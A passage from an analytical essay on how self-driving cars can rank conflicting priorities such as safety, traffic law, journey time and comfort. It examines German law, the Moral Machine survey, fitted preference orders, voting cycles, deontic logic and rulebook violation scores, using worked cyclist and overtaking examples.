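A parliament is an obvious candidate for deciding the preference order, because voters can replace it and courts can enforce its decisions. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), describes Germany as an international pioneer in automated driving legislation.

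The legislation followed 20 rules published in June 2017 by an ethics commission, which Germany's transport ministry had set up under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Under these rules, when an accident is unavoidable, protecting human life comes before protecting animals and property. Cars may not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected offsetting one victim against another, although it accepted that programming cars in general to injure fewer people may be justifiable. It considered a true dilemma between one life and another too dependent on the situation to standardise in advance.

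The members could not settle how a car should treat its own passengers compared with people who had no part in creating the risk. Their explanation gives programmers little guidance. According to Behavioral Scientist, they said that the driver should not be saved unconditionally, but that the driver's wellbeing should not come last either.

Parliament wrote part of the commission's order into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the federal government's bill, aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation, at first in defined areas. It led to section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which lists what the technical equipment of such a vehicle must be able to do. Subsection 2 makes three demands on the system for avoiding accidents:

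- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not provide for any further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

This preference order puts human life first and requires the car to rank a child and a pensioner equally. It rules out choosing between people by personal characteristics, but the number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so the wording doesn't settle whether a car may endanger one person to spare three.

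The same subsection also requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules without human help in ordinary driving. If it could continue only by breaking them, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, typically by stopping in a safe place, and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. A vehicle that could pass a double-parked van only by crossing a solid line would therefore stop and ask the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre. It would follow a cyclist, because it can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed, although most of the experts who told Suryana and colleagues what the car should do wanted it to overtake.

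The German order is public and binds every manufacturer equally, but it is incomplete. Its "highest priority" for human life is clear when a car must hit either a person or a fence. Nearly all driving, though, puts somebody's life at a very small risk, and one of Suryana's experts pointed out that a demand for zero risk could keep the car from moving at all. The law doesn't fix how small a risk to a cyclist must be before a car may take it to save 18 seconds, so the manufacturer still has to decide.

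### An order taken from the public

Legislators can misjudge what people want, but researchers can ask people directly. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest such survey, which used a website to collect 40 million decisions in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session showed a visitor 13 unavoidable crashes. For each one, the visitor chose between two outcomes, typically by letting the car stay on course or making it swerve. Twelve of the scenarios tested six characteristics of the potential victims, two each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and the thirteenth was random. The scenarios also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve. By comparing many choices,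 the researchers could estimate how much each factor affected whom visitors spared.

The three preferences that stood out were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. MIT News reports that most respondents also spared law-abiding bystanders over people breaking the law, such as jaywalkers.

Preferences mostly ran in the same direction across countries but differed in strength. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. Respondents in the cluster that included East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally. Those in Latin American and French-influenced countries more strongly favoured sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status. North American and many European respondents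 were more inclined to let the car stay on course. Respondents in poorer countries, where people may be more used to lax enforcement, were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

These differences matter to a company that sells the same car everywhere. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of a design that makes passengers safer as long as pedestrians follow the rules, and so makes jaywalkers less safe. Approval of such a design would vary by country, and the strength of each country's rule of law would help predict it.

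The same article warns programmers and regulators against treating the results as instructions. The public can be ill-informed and biased, and few would defend a policy based on the respondents' fairly strong preference for sparing people of higher status. The preference for sparing the young is easier to defend, but German law forbids manufacturers to build it in. The visitors to the website also selected themselves, so their 40 million decisions are not a representative sample of public opinion.

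Gros and colleagues make a different objection, that respondents' choices don't show the reasons behind them. Respondents may have spared children because children are less able to get out of the way, or because they have lived fewer years. The first would also be a reason to spare a frail pensioner, while the second would be a reason not to. A developer who knows only that people spare children can't tell which principle to write down.

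The Moral Machine is better evidence of what people will object to than of what cars should do. A manufacturer that plans to depart from a strong local preference, or a legislator who has banned cars from acting on one, can at least expect to have to explain why.

### An order built by researchers

Researchers can try to repair these faults by choosing the considerations on principle and asking people for their reasons. Gros and colleagues do this with "augmented utilitarianism". Classical utilitarianism judges an action by how much wellbeing it produces. The augmented version also counts features of the action, such as whether it is lawful, and of the agent. It is meant to describe what a society values, and leaves it to that society to set the content. In its simplest form, a car would score each possible outcome x with a weighted sum:

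U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Aᵢ(x) is the amount of attribute i in the outcome, such as the severity of an injury. The function uᵢ turns that amount into a measure of how good or bad it is, the weight wᵢ sets how much the attribute counts, and Σᵢ adds up the weighted measures. The car picks the outcome with the highest total. Because the weights are explicit, people can inspect them and revise them when values change.

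The researchers took their starting list from medical ethics, where doctors also have to allocate scarce help. It included controversial entries, such as deciding by lottery and "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life. The 100 participants rated social status lowest in both kinds of scenario, whereas it came fifth in the Moral Machine. Just under half thought the list was incomplete, and participants' suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

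All this makes the list better argued, but the raters were no more representative than the Moral Machine's. Gros and colleagues recruited them on a campus, and all were under 35. The researchers call the sample potentially biased and leave it to the legislator to decide which attributes a car should take into account.

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used people's choices to estimate the weights, which ratings of relevance don't supply. They asked 89 people, most of them students, to choose between pairs of outcomes that differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's age, legality and environmental damage. Participants could also reject both. The researchers excluded two people who failed checks and looked for the weights that best explained the remaining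 choices.

Their formula works in two stages. If one action leads to at most a minor injury and the other to a serious injury or a death, the car takes the less harmful one, whatever else is at stake. If both outcomes are mild or both are severe, a weighted sum determines the choice. The researchers adopted the first stage because participants in a pilot study had behaved that way. The main experiment couldn't test it, because no question offered a choice between a mild outcome and a severe one.

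The second stage's formula can rank killing someone while obeying traffic law above seriously injuring them while breaking it, which few people would accept. In severe cases, a serious injury adds 0.455 to an outcome's score, a death subtracts 0.697, and a severe violation of traffic law subtracts 1.87. If everything else is equal, a car that stays within the law and kills someone scores −0.697, while one that commits a severe violation and seriously injures them scores −1.415.

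The students probably didn't hold that view. Several of the estimated weights were closely correlated, which makes each one unreliable on its own. The model predicted 63.8 percent of choices correctly, and guessing would have got about half right, since participants seldom rejected both options. But because the researchers published the weights, anyone can do this subtraction and object to the result.

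### An order chosen by the owner

If people disagree about values, each person could choose the values for their own car. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that a passenger could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic to set how the car weighs the passenger's life against the lives of others. Tesla's rolling stop was a modest example of such an ethics setting, since drivers decided whether to enable it.

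Ethics settings respect moral disagreement and keep responsibility with an identifiable person. Human drivers already decide how much room to leave a cyclist, so a setting would not deprive anyone of something they now have. But the cyclist, who bears much of the risk, has no control over the setting.

Owners also have an incentive to choose settings that leave everyone worse off, including themselves. Imagine that two cars share a road, and that each passenger faces a risk of 10 injuries per million trips when both cars are impartial. Turning the knob to egoistic lowers one's own passenger's risk by 1 and raises the other passenger's by 3. With these invented figures, the risk to one's own passenger is:

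| | Other car impartial | Other car egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Own car egoistic | 9 | 12 |

Whatever the other owner does, the egoistic setting lowers an owner's risk by 1. If both choose it, each faces a risk of 12 when it could have been 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices produce a worse result for everyone. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should therefore make one setting mandatory. People do seem drawn to the egoistic setting, since respondents in a well-known survey approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but didn't want to buy one.

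The objection is much weaker for choices that affect only the people in the car. One of Suryana's experts wanted cars to adapt to whether a passenger cares about getting home quickly. A manufacturer could rank safety and law the same way in every car and let passengers choose between a fast ride and a smooth one when the available paths are equally safe and lawful. A cyclist would then know what to expect from every car of that make.

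### An order fitted to human judgements

People often find it easier to say which of two drives they prefer than to rank abstract values. Chang and colleagues looked for priority orders that match such judgements. They used an existing dataset, Reasonable Crowd, with 92 traffic situations. For each situation, people had compared several possible paths for the car, two at a time. In one comparison, eight people preferred the first path and two preferred the second.

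The researchers began with a default order of five groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability and precautions. They arranged these in a rulebook, a set of rules with violation scores and a priority order, which can be used to rank two paths. Its ranking matched the pooled human preference in 80.9 percent of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the same human judgements, matched it in 82.3 percent, but its results are much harder to explain.

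They then adjusted the order to fit each situation:

1. Measure how often the current order agrees with the human preferences.
2. Swap two groups, measure the agreement again and undo the swap. Repeat this for every pair of groups.
3. If at least one swap raised the agreement, adopt the one that raised it most.
4. Start again from the new order, and stop when no swap brings an improvement.

Safety-critical rules always stayed on top, which left four groups to rearrange, with six possible swaps per round and 24 possible orders. Agreement rose to 85.97 percent, the same as the best result from trying all 24 orders. A more cautious version, which swaps only neighbouring groups and so stays closer to the original order, reached 85.08 percent. Both versions took two rounds.

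In one situation, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favours swerving to give them more room, because it ranks safety-enhancing rules above predictability. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Swapping the two groups of rules produces the preferred answer, but arguably for the wrong reason. The judges may have cared about who was responsible, which isn't on the list. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause. A fitted order can compensate for a missing value by moving one that is on the list, and then give the wrong answer when a pedestrian comes close through no fault of their own.

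The gain of five percentage points is also less impressive than it looks, because the method picks the best of 24 orders for each situation and scores it on the same judgements used to choose it. Chang and colleagues report no test of these adjusted orders on held-back judgements, so their accuracy on new judgements is unknown. The typical person in the dataset agreed with the pooled preference only about 84 percent of the time, so some of the improvement may come from fitting chance differences in who judged which pair.

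The results don't cover the choice between law and time, because limitations of the dataset forced the researchers to leave out progress and comfort. Hardly anyone could use a declaration that gave a separate order for each of 92 situations, so publishing a few exceptions would be more practical. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might put progress above road compliance, and that a car with weakened brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

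### When majorities go round in a circle

Any method that relies on many people's views has to combine them, and a majority vote, the most obvious way, doesn't always produce an order. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all put safety first and disagree only about what comes next.

| | Next after safety | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | law | time | comfort |
| Ben | time | comfort | law |
| Carla | comfort | law | time |

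Ana and Carla put law above time, so law beats time by two votes to one. Ana and Ben put time above comfort, so time beats comfort. But Ben and Carla put comfort above law, so comfort beats law. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent.

A car that followed the majority on each question would stay behind the cyclist, because law ranks above time. It would accelerate hard to save a few seconds, because time ranks above comfort, and it would cross a solid line to avoid a bumpy puddle, because comfort ranks above law. If each of three paths served one of these values at the expense of the other two, two of the three people would prefer a different path whichever one the car took.

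Holding the votes one after another only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order can make any of the three win without changing anyone's vote. If the group first votes between law and time, law wins and then loses to comfort. If it starts with time and comfort, time wins and then loses to law. If it starts with comfort and law, comfort wins and then loses to time.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better voting rules can't remove the difficulty altogether. With three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must sometimes depart from a unanimous preference, let the order of two options depend on what people think of a third, or always copy one person's ranking.

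Statistical pooling has the same problem. To combine the judgements in Reasonable Crowd, Chang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each path a strength s and estimates the chance that people prefer path a to path b as sₐ/(sₐ + s_b). If eight people out of ten prefer a, and there are no other paths, a gets four times the strength of b. Strengths are numbers, so they can't form a circle. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the model would give law, time and comfort equal strength. With less evenly balanced votes, it might return an order even when the majorities form a circle, but that order would contradict at least one of the majorities.

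Cycles are less likely where people broadly agree, as they do that safety comes first. They become a risk among lower-ranked values, and the developer's choice of which values to list affects whether one occurs. Ana, Ben and Carla have no majority order when comfort is on the list, but if the developer leaves it off, they vote only on law and time, and law wins. A developer who claims to follow the public therefore has to publish the list and the voting rule along with the result.

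## Writing norms down and ranking those that conflict

A car can't use a ranking such as "safety first, then the law, then time" until somebody has specified what counts as breaking the law. Legislators write traffic rules for drivers, who use judgement to fill the gaps, but software needs a condition it can test. Developers therefore have to turn each norm into a formula before they can rank it, and how they do this affects other road users.

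### From a road rule to a formula

The speed limit is about the easiest case. The rule applies on every road that has a limit, and the car complies if

v(t) ≤ v_max(t) at every time t,

where v(t) is its speed at time t and v_max(t) is the limit on the stretch of road it is then using.

Many rules also depend on the order of events. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a formula can require a car facing a red light to stop before it reaches the junction. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) lists formulas of this kind for following distance and overtaking on German motorways, and for right of way at urban junctions. A program can check a drive against them. But if the law requires only a "sufficient" distance, whoever writes the formula has to supply the number.

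Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, stay closer to the legal text. They write the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into if-then rules. Under their red-light rule, a vehicle may be violating the ban on entering the junction if its light is red and it has not stopped. A car still braking before the line also meets that condition, so something else has to limit the rule to cars that have reached it.

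The Highway Code uses a capitalised "MUST" for duties imposed directly by legislation. Most of its other advice describes good driving in phrases such as "take extra care". A human driver knows roughly what that means, but a developer has to decide whether it means driving more slowly, leaving a wider gap or checking the side road twice.

### Two teams and the same two rules

An experiment with two Nevada traffic rules shows how far such decisions can diverge. It involved a team from Motional, which develops self-driving cars, and a team from Kontrol, whose products check whether a vehicle obeys traffic law. They chose a rule requiring drivers to yield at intersections because it calls for judgement, and a rule requiring them to signal before turning because it contains numbers. The teams agreed on a template with fields for a rule's purpose, its scope and the condition for breaking it, and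 then worked independently.

The two teams used much of the same mathematics but read the law differently. Motional's team looked for the intention behind each rule and wrote formulas that were broader and stricter than the text. Kontrol's team kept as close to the wording as it could and assumed that other rules covered whatever the text left out. For example, the signalling rule sets a minimum distance but no maximum, and only Motional's team added a maximum, which it took from other sources.

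The yielding rule depends on which part of the intersection a car must leave free. On a strict reading, the yielding car may not enter until the car with priority has left the whole intersection, while on a lenient reading it only has to stay out of the area where their paths cross until the car with priority has left that area. Suppose the car with priority leaves the shared area after three seconds and the intersection after five, and the yielding car enters the intersection at four seconds. The yielding car has then broken the rule on the strict reading but obeyed it on the lenient one. In some uses, the formula also needs a forecast of where the other car will go, and companies mostly have their own methods for that.

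The signalling rule looked simpler. A driver must signal for at least the last 100 feet before turning in a business or residential district, and for at least 300 feet elsewhere. If d is the distance over which the signal was on, this gives

- business or residential district: d ≥ 100 ft
- anywhere else: d ≥ 300 ft

To apply the turn-signal rule, the car has to know what kind of district it is in. A driver who turns into a street and wants to turn off again after 80 feet can't comply. Nevada also forbids drivers to travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, which on one reading conflicts with the 300 feet of signalling required outside built-up areas. Read literally, the rule could also apply to swerving round an obstacle, since that could count as a turn.

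The intended use also affected the formulas. Kontrol wanted to check cars while they were driving, when a program may have data on only a short part of the route, so its team had to consider what information would be available then.

Two teams and two rules are a very small sample, and the teams reported where interpretations can differ but did not compare their formulas line by line. Still, both companies could truthfully say that their cars obey the yielding rule even if the cars behaved differently at the same intersection. A cyclist therefore learns fairly little from a public ranking that puts "the law" second unless the developer also publishes how it interprets the rules that matter most to cyclists.

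### Why two duties can break the logic

Once the norms are formulas, a program can reason with them. Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(a) means "a is obligatory". Permission can be defined using O, since an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. In the usual interpretation, a is obligatory if it happens in every situation where everybody does everything they should. The standard system assumes that at least one such situation is possible.

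That assumption fails in the earlier dilemma, where the car must not cross the solid line or come within 1.5 metres of a cyclist who rides out of a side path. Let c stand for "the car crosses the line" and g for "the car keeps the 1.5-metre gap".

1. O(not c), from the rule about the line.
2. O(g), from the rule about the gap.
3. If g, then c, because on this stretch of road the car can keep the gap only by crossing.
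4. O(c), from 2 and 3, because whatever a duty unavoidably involves is also a duty.
5. O(c and not c), from 1 and 4, because two duties combine into a duty to do both.
6. Not O(c and not c), because the system rules out any duty to do the impossible.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single conflict on the road makes the whole set of rules useless. The program could now derive that the car must speed up, that it must not, and that it must do something unrelated to the situation.

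A logician can stop the derivation by giving up one of its steps. Without line 6, the system allows a duty to do the impossible. This doesn't help, because an impossible act logically implies every other act, so by the principle in line 4 everything becomes obligatory. Without line 5, the duty to cross and the duty not to cross can't be combined. The logic stays consistent, but the program can no longer combine a duty to slow down and a duty to signal into a duty to do both. It also still has no basis for deciding whether to cross.

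### Duties that can give way

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that most duties are *prima facie* duties, which bind us unless a weightier one overrides them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts for something, so the person ought to make it up to the friend.

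On this view, lines 1 and 2 of the derivation describe prima facie duties. The car actually has to fulfil only the weightier one, so the two never combine into an impossible duty. If the oncoming lane is empty, the duty to keep clear of the cyclist is presumably weightier, but the duty not to cross the line still gives the car a reason to cross no further than necessary and to return soon.

In *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019), Kulicki and his co-authors combine Ross's theory with a multi-valued logic, one that has more values than "true" and "false". They call their model a "Deontic Machine" and mean it either to control a car or to assess what a car has done. They cite a 1977 article by the logician Nuel Belnap about a computer that receives information from several sources. Those sources may report that a statement is true, that it is false, both or neither. If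 they report both, the computer records the disagreement and carries on.

Belnap's four values are easy to apply to norms, which can require an action, forbid it, do both or do neither. The table applies these values to the cyclist who rides out of the side path, with an extra rule that a car must slow down for a hazard. It illustrates the approach in simplified form and doesn't reproduce the machine's own tables.

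| Action | Required by | Forbidden by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | hazard rule | no rule | required |
| Cross the line | gap rule | line rule | both |
| Stay in the lane | line rule | gap rule | both |
| Sound the horn | no rule | no rule | neither |

The conflict over the line no longer affects other conclusions. "Both" is an ordinary value, so the program can't derive anything about the horn from it. The car brakes because no rule forbids it, and only the choice between crossing the line and staying in the lane remains unresolved. If the developer declares that the gap rule outweighs the line rule, "cross the line" changes from "both" to "required", and "stay in the lane" changes to "forbidden".

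The four values show where a priority is needed but don't set one, and neither does Ross. He thought that some duties generally outweigh others, such as the duty not to harm people over the duty to help them. But he denied that any general rule settles every conflict, so people have to judge the particular case. A developer who builds a car on his theory must therefore write down in advance which duty takes priority, which Ross thought could not be done fully.

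### The tree, the dog and the street lamp

Formal argumentation is one way to write down such priorities. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* uses it in a system called LeSAC, whose explanation of a car that hits a tree appeared earlier as an example. The steps behind that explanation show exactly what the developer has to rank.

LeSAC distinguishes strict rules, which always hold, from norms, which other norms can override. The developer links each norm to legal or ethical principles and ranks the principles. An argument is a chain of rules and norms that leads from the facts to a conclusion. When two arguments have incompatible conclusions, LeSAC compares the principles linked to the last norm in each and favors the argument with the higher-ranked principle.

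In the example, a dog called Pongo is standing in the road. The safety of citizens' lives ranks highest, followed by a legal ban on deliberately harming animals. The ethical principle that an animal's life counts for more than property, as long as people are safe, ranks below both.

1. Roger, the passenger, is a citizen, so the car must keep him safe. The example assumes that hard braking would endanger him, so the car must not brake hard.
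2. Pongo is alive, so the car must not hurt him, and therefore it must brake hard.
3. These conclusions clash. The argument against braking rests on the safety of citizens and the argument for braking on the value of animals compared with property, so the argument for braking loses.
4. The car still has a duty not to hurt Pongo, and it may now refrain from braking hard, so it must swerve.
5. Swerving produces a duty to hit the tree and spare the lamp, and another to hit the lamp and spare the car. The car can't do both. Both duties rest on the same principle, so the ranking doesn't separate them.
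6. The manufacturer prefers hitting the tree, which cancels the duty to hit the lamp.

The manufacturer's preference counts only in a tie, so the manufacturer can't use it to put the bodywork ahead of Roger. Cancelling a duty doesn't forbid the action it required. If the duty to protect a passenger cancels the duty to protect a dog, the car may still protect the dog whenever it can protect both.

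LeSAC's formal explanation for choosing the tree lists the norms about Roger, Pongo and swerving, and the principles that decided between them. It omits the manufacturer's preference, although that preference alone decided between the tree and the lamp. The accompanying plain-language explanation includes the preference and gives a possible reason for it, which is that hitting a street lamp might cause more follow-up problems. According to that explanation, the designer doesn't have to go into more detail.

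For normative transparency, the manufacturer should list its preference for the tree first and give the reason for it, because only the manufacturer knows this part of the ranking. The law and public values are already open to inspection, at least in principle.

What the car protects first also depends on how the developer classifies things. In a related example, Roger is alone in the car with Pongo, a dog, and the car must protect Roger first because he is a citizen. If an automated driving system takes Roger's place and the developer classifies it as property, the car must protect Pongo first under the same ranking.

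Two companies could publish the same ranking of norms and still build cars that act differently, because there is more than one way to compare arguments. LeSAC normally compares them by the last norm in each chain, but users can have it consider the whole chain and judge each argument by its weakest norm. Suppose safety ranks above law, and law above courtesy. One argument relies on a courtesy norm and then a safety norm, while its rival relies on a legal norm alone. The first argument wins when the last norm counts but loses when the weakest one does.

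LeSAC can resolve a conflict between two duties only if at least one of them rests on a norm that can be overridden. If a developer declares two absolute duties, such as never crossing a solid line and never coming within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, the original contradiction returns when they conflict.

One of the published axioms also seems to contain a misprint. Under the printed version, if the car prefers one action to another, a duty to do the preferred action implies a duty to do the other. Another rule cancels that second duty in this case, which contradicts the axiom. An example in the same paper uses the axiom the other way round, which is surely the intended version. Formal notation makes such an error easy to prove, but someone still has to check for it before the ranking is used in a car.

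### Exceptions to the traffic rules

Some conflicts between norms come up often enough for lawmakers to settle them in advance with an exception. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, a monitor with the view of a roadside camera records every vehicle that goes through a red light as a potential violation. A second program then checks whether the vehicle had permission. It classes an ordinary car's violation as punishable, but an ambulance has permission, so its violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. The system still records that the ambulance went through a red light, and the exception is a rule that anyone can read.

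Human drivers often manage without written exceptions to traffic rules. For example, they creep over a red light to let a fire engine through and rely on the police to be sensible about it. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that this is harder for an automated car. The car records its own speed and position, so anyone with the data can find even tiny breaches. It also has no driver to decide on the spot, so the developer has to decide beforehand.

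One paper looked at what people want from automated cars in two situations, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the kerb. It drew mainly on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities and others. Because respondents chose to reply, the balance of opinion among them is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

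Some respondents wanted no exceptions to speed limits, partly because they thought any tolerance would become the new limit. Others could imagine a car briefly speeding to finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic, or slowing gradually where a lower limit begins. Some suggested a maximum of five or ten seconds. Nobody wanted automated cars to go much faster than the limit.

Opinions on mounting the kerb depended on the purpose. Most respondents would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Many thought a car should never do it at speed.

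UK law already has an exception here. A driver who mounts the pavement escapes conviction by proving that the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. A court can apply those words afterwards, with witnesses and plenty of time. A car would need something closer to this:

The car must not mount the kerb unless it would otherwise probably hit someone, its sensors detect nobody on the pavement, and it is moving at walking pace.

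This version is stricter than the law in some respects and looser in others. It doesn't cover fires, for example. The word "probably" also needs a numerical threshold, but a pedestrian could read this version and object to it.

Reed and colleagues doubt that such lists can be long enough, because nobody can foresee every emergency. They want legislators, after public consultation, to enact an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions in any situation. The car would break a traffic rule whenever that gave a better score, and after a collision the manufacturer could use the formula to show why the car acted as it did. Manufacturers could still make their cars drive in a sporty or comfortable style within the limits set by the formula.

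They are right that a list will have gaps. A formula covers cases its authors never thought of, and an elected legislature has a better claim to set it than a carmaker. But a formula is much harder to read than a list, and the people it affects may not notice what it permits. Leon Kester, one of the co-authors, later worked on the survey whose estimated weights could favour killing someone lawfully over seriously injuring them unlawfully, which became clear only after a subtraction. A legislature could reduce this danger by listing exceptions for the foreseeable cases and enacting a formula for the rest.

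Other road users need to know about the exceptions, whatever form they take. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Its author suspected that the way the automated vehicles stopped and waited at intersections was partly responsible. They may well have obeyed the law more exactly than the drivers behind them expected. A car that breaks a rule for a good but unannounced reason can surprise people in the same way.

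### Priorities that change at the border

A car that crosses a border, or that a company sells abroad, faces another set of norms and perhaps another ranking. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, take a car that complies with UK law and adapt it for the United States. They give every rule two numbers. The first shows which country it comes from, and the second shows its legal force:

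- 4 for something the law demands or prohibits
- 3 for something desirable
- 2 for a recommendation
- 1 for a permission

UK law requires the car to drive on the left, and US law requires it to drive on the right. Both rules have force 4, so the car follows the law of the country where it will be used, the United States, and drives on the right. The UK prohibits turning at a red light, with force 4, while the US only allows it, with force 1. The rule with the higher force takes precedence, so the car waits at the light even in the United States. Waiting breaks no US law, though it may confuse the drivers behind.

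A developer who dislikes this result can choose another policy. Yu and colleagues describe three, each a short statement that a company could publish. "Minimal adjustment" adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps any of the original country's rules that don't conflict with them. "Maximum consistency" follows the highest-priority country's rules throughout, which here would let the car turn on red. "Caution first" keeps every requirement from both countries that doesn't conflict.

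The numbers measure how binding a rule is rather than how important it is. In the UK list, displaying a number plate has force 4, while keeping two seconds behind the car in front has force 3. The scheme is useful for finding out what a foreign market requires, but a developer who presented it as a ranking of values would be declaring that number plates matter more than preventing rear-end collisions, which few people believe.

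### Small breaches and large ones

The methods so far treat a norm as something a car either obeys or breaks. This is often enough to choose between different norms, but it can fail badly when every available action breaks the same norm.

Suppose the developer ranks the 1.5-metre gap above the ban on crossing the line. When the cyclist rides out, the car's only options are to cross the line and pass the cyclist at 1.4 metres, or to stay in its lane and pass at 20 centimetres.

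| Option | 1.5-metre gap | Solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | broken | broken |
| Stay in the lane | broken | obeyed |

Both options leave the cyclist less than 1.5 metres and so break the higher norm. The choice then depends on the lower norm, which is not to cross the painted line. The car therefore stays in its lane and passes 20 centimetres from the cyclist, although its developer ranked the cyclist first. It would have crossed the line if doing so had left the full 1.5 metres.

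The car can also make the opposite mistake. If staying in the lane left a gap of 1.49 metres and crossing the line gave the full 1.5 metres, the car would cross to gain one centimetre. That gain doesn't justify crossing, but the ranking can't reflect this because it treats a shortfall of one centimetre as the same breach as one of 1.3 metres.

A developer could add more norms, such as one requiring a gap of one metre and another requiring half a metre, and rank them all above the line. The car would then choose a gap of 1.4 metres over one of 20 centimetres, because only the narrower gap breaks the added norms. It would still treat 40 and 20 centimetres as equal, and telling them apart would take yet another norm. Measuring the size of the breach directly is simpler than adding enough norms to approximate it. Manas and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic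 that returns a number for how far a drive satisfies or misses a rule.

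## Ranking outcomes by how far they break each rule

A developer can measure how far each action breaks a rule. If the safe gap for passing a cyclist is 1.5 metres, passing at 20 centimetres falls short by 1.3 metres, and passing at 1.4 metres falls short by only 0.1 metres. A car programmed to rank the gap rule above the rule against crossing a solid line will cross the line to reduce the shortfall. A rulebook builds a whole preference order from measurements like these. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. The company used rulebooks to specify how its cars should drive.

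### Rules as violation scores

An outcome in a rulebook covers the observable movements of the car and everyone around it, but not what happened inside the software. A rule r gives each outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x fully complies. If r(x) < r(y), then y breaks the rule further than x does. Comfort and journey time can be rules in this sense, as can traffic laws.

A rulebook excludes no outcome in advance, so it still ranks the collisions when every path ends in one. A planner that treats its rules as hard limits finds no path in that case. Developers therefore have to decide what the car should do when it must break a rule, which they do by choosing how to score violations. Censi and colleagues take a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score whether it does so slightly or by a lot. They suggest scoring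 the time above the limit instead, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed.

These two scores can rank outcomes differently. Suppose a car can finish overtaking with four seconds at up to 50 km/h or with two seconds at up to 60 km/h. The 60 km/h option ranks better on time alone (2 against 4), but the 50 km/h option ranks better on the multiplied score (20 against 30).

For collisions with people, the 2019 paper suggests scoring outcomes by the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies. Energy grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes from 50 to 35 km/h before impact roughly halves its score. But the score is the same whether one person absorbs all the energy or two people absorb half each, and whether those outcomes are equally bad is a moral question.

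*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives each rule a violation score from 0 to 1 for a single moment, another for a single instance of the rule, such as one of several road users the car must keep clear of, and a total over all instances. Somebody has to choose how to combine the instance scores into the total. If one path scores 0.3 for each of two cyclists and another scores 0.5 for one and zero for the other, adding the scores favors the second path, while taking the worst score favors the first.

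The threshold at which a score starts to rise matters just as much. Censi and colleagues propose that cars learn the minimum gap to an obstacle from data, so they adapt to the local driving culture. They argue that this can't compromise safety, because the safety rules remain the highest-ranked. That may be true of a rule against collisions, but the size of the gap also affects a cyclist's safety.

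In the cyclist example, the narrow pass falls 0.6 metres short of the safe gap. If the safe gap is 1.5 metres, the car passes 0.9 metres from the cyclist. If the car learns from local drivers that 0.9 metres is enough, the shortfall disappears. The narrow pass then crosses no line, takes no longer than the wide pass and breaks no clearance rule, so it comes first under every possible ranking. A developer could change the car's behaviour without changing the declared order, so the declaration should include the scores.

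### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

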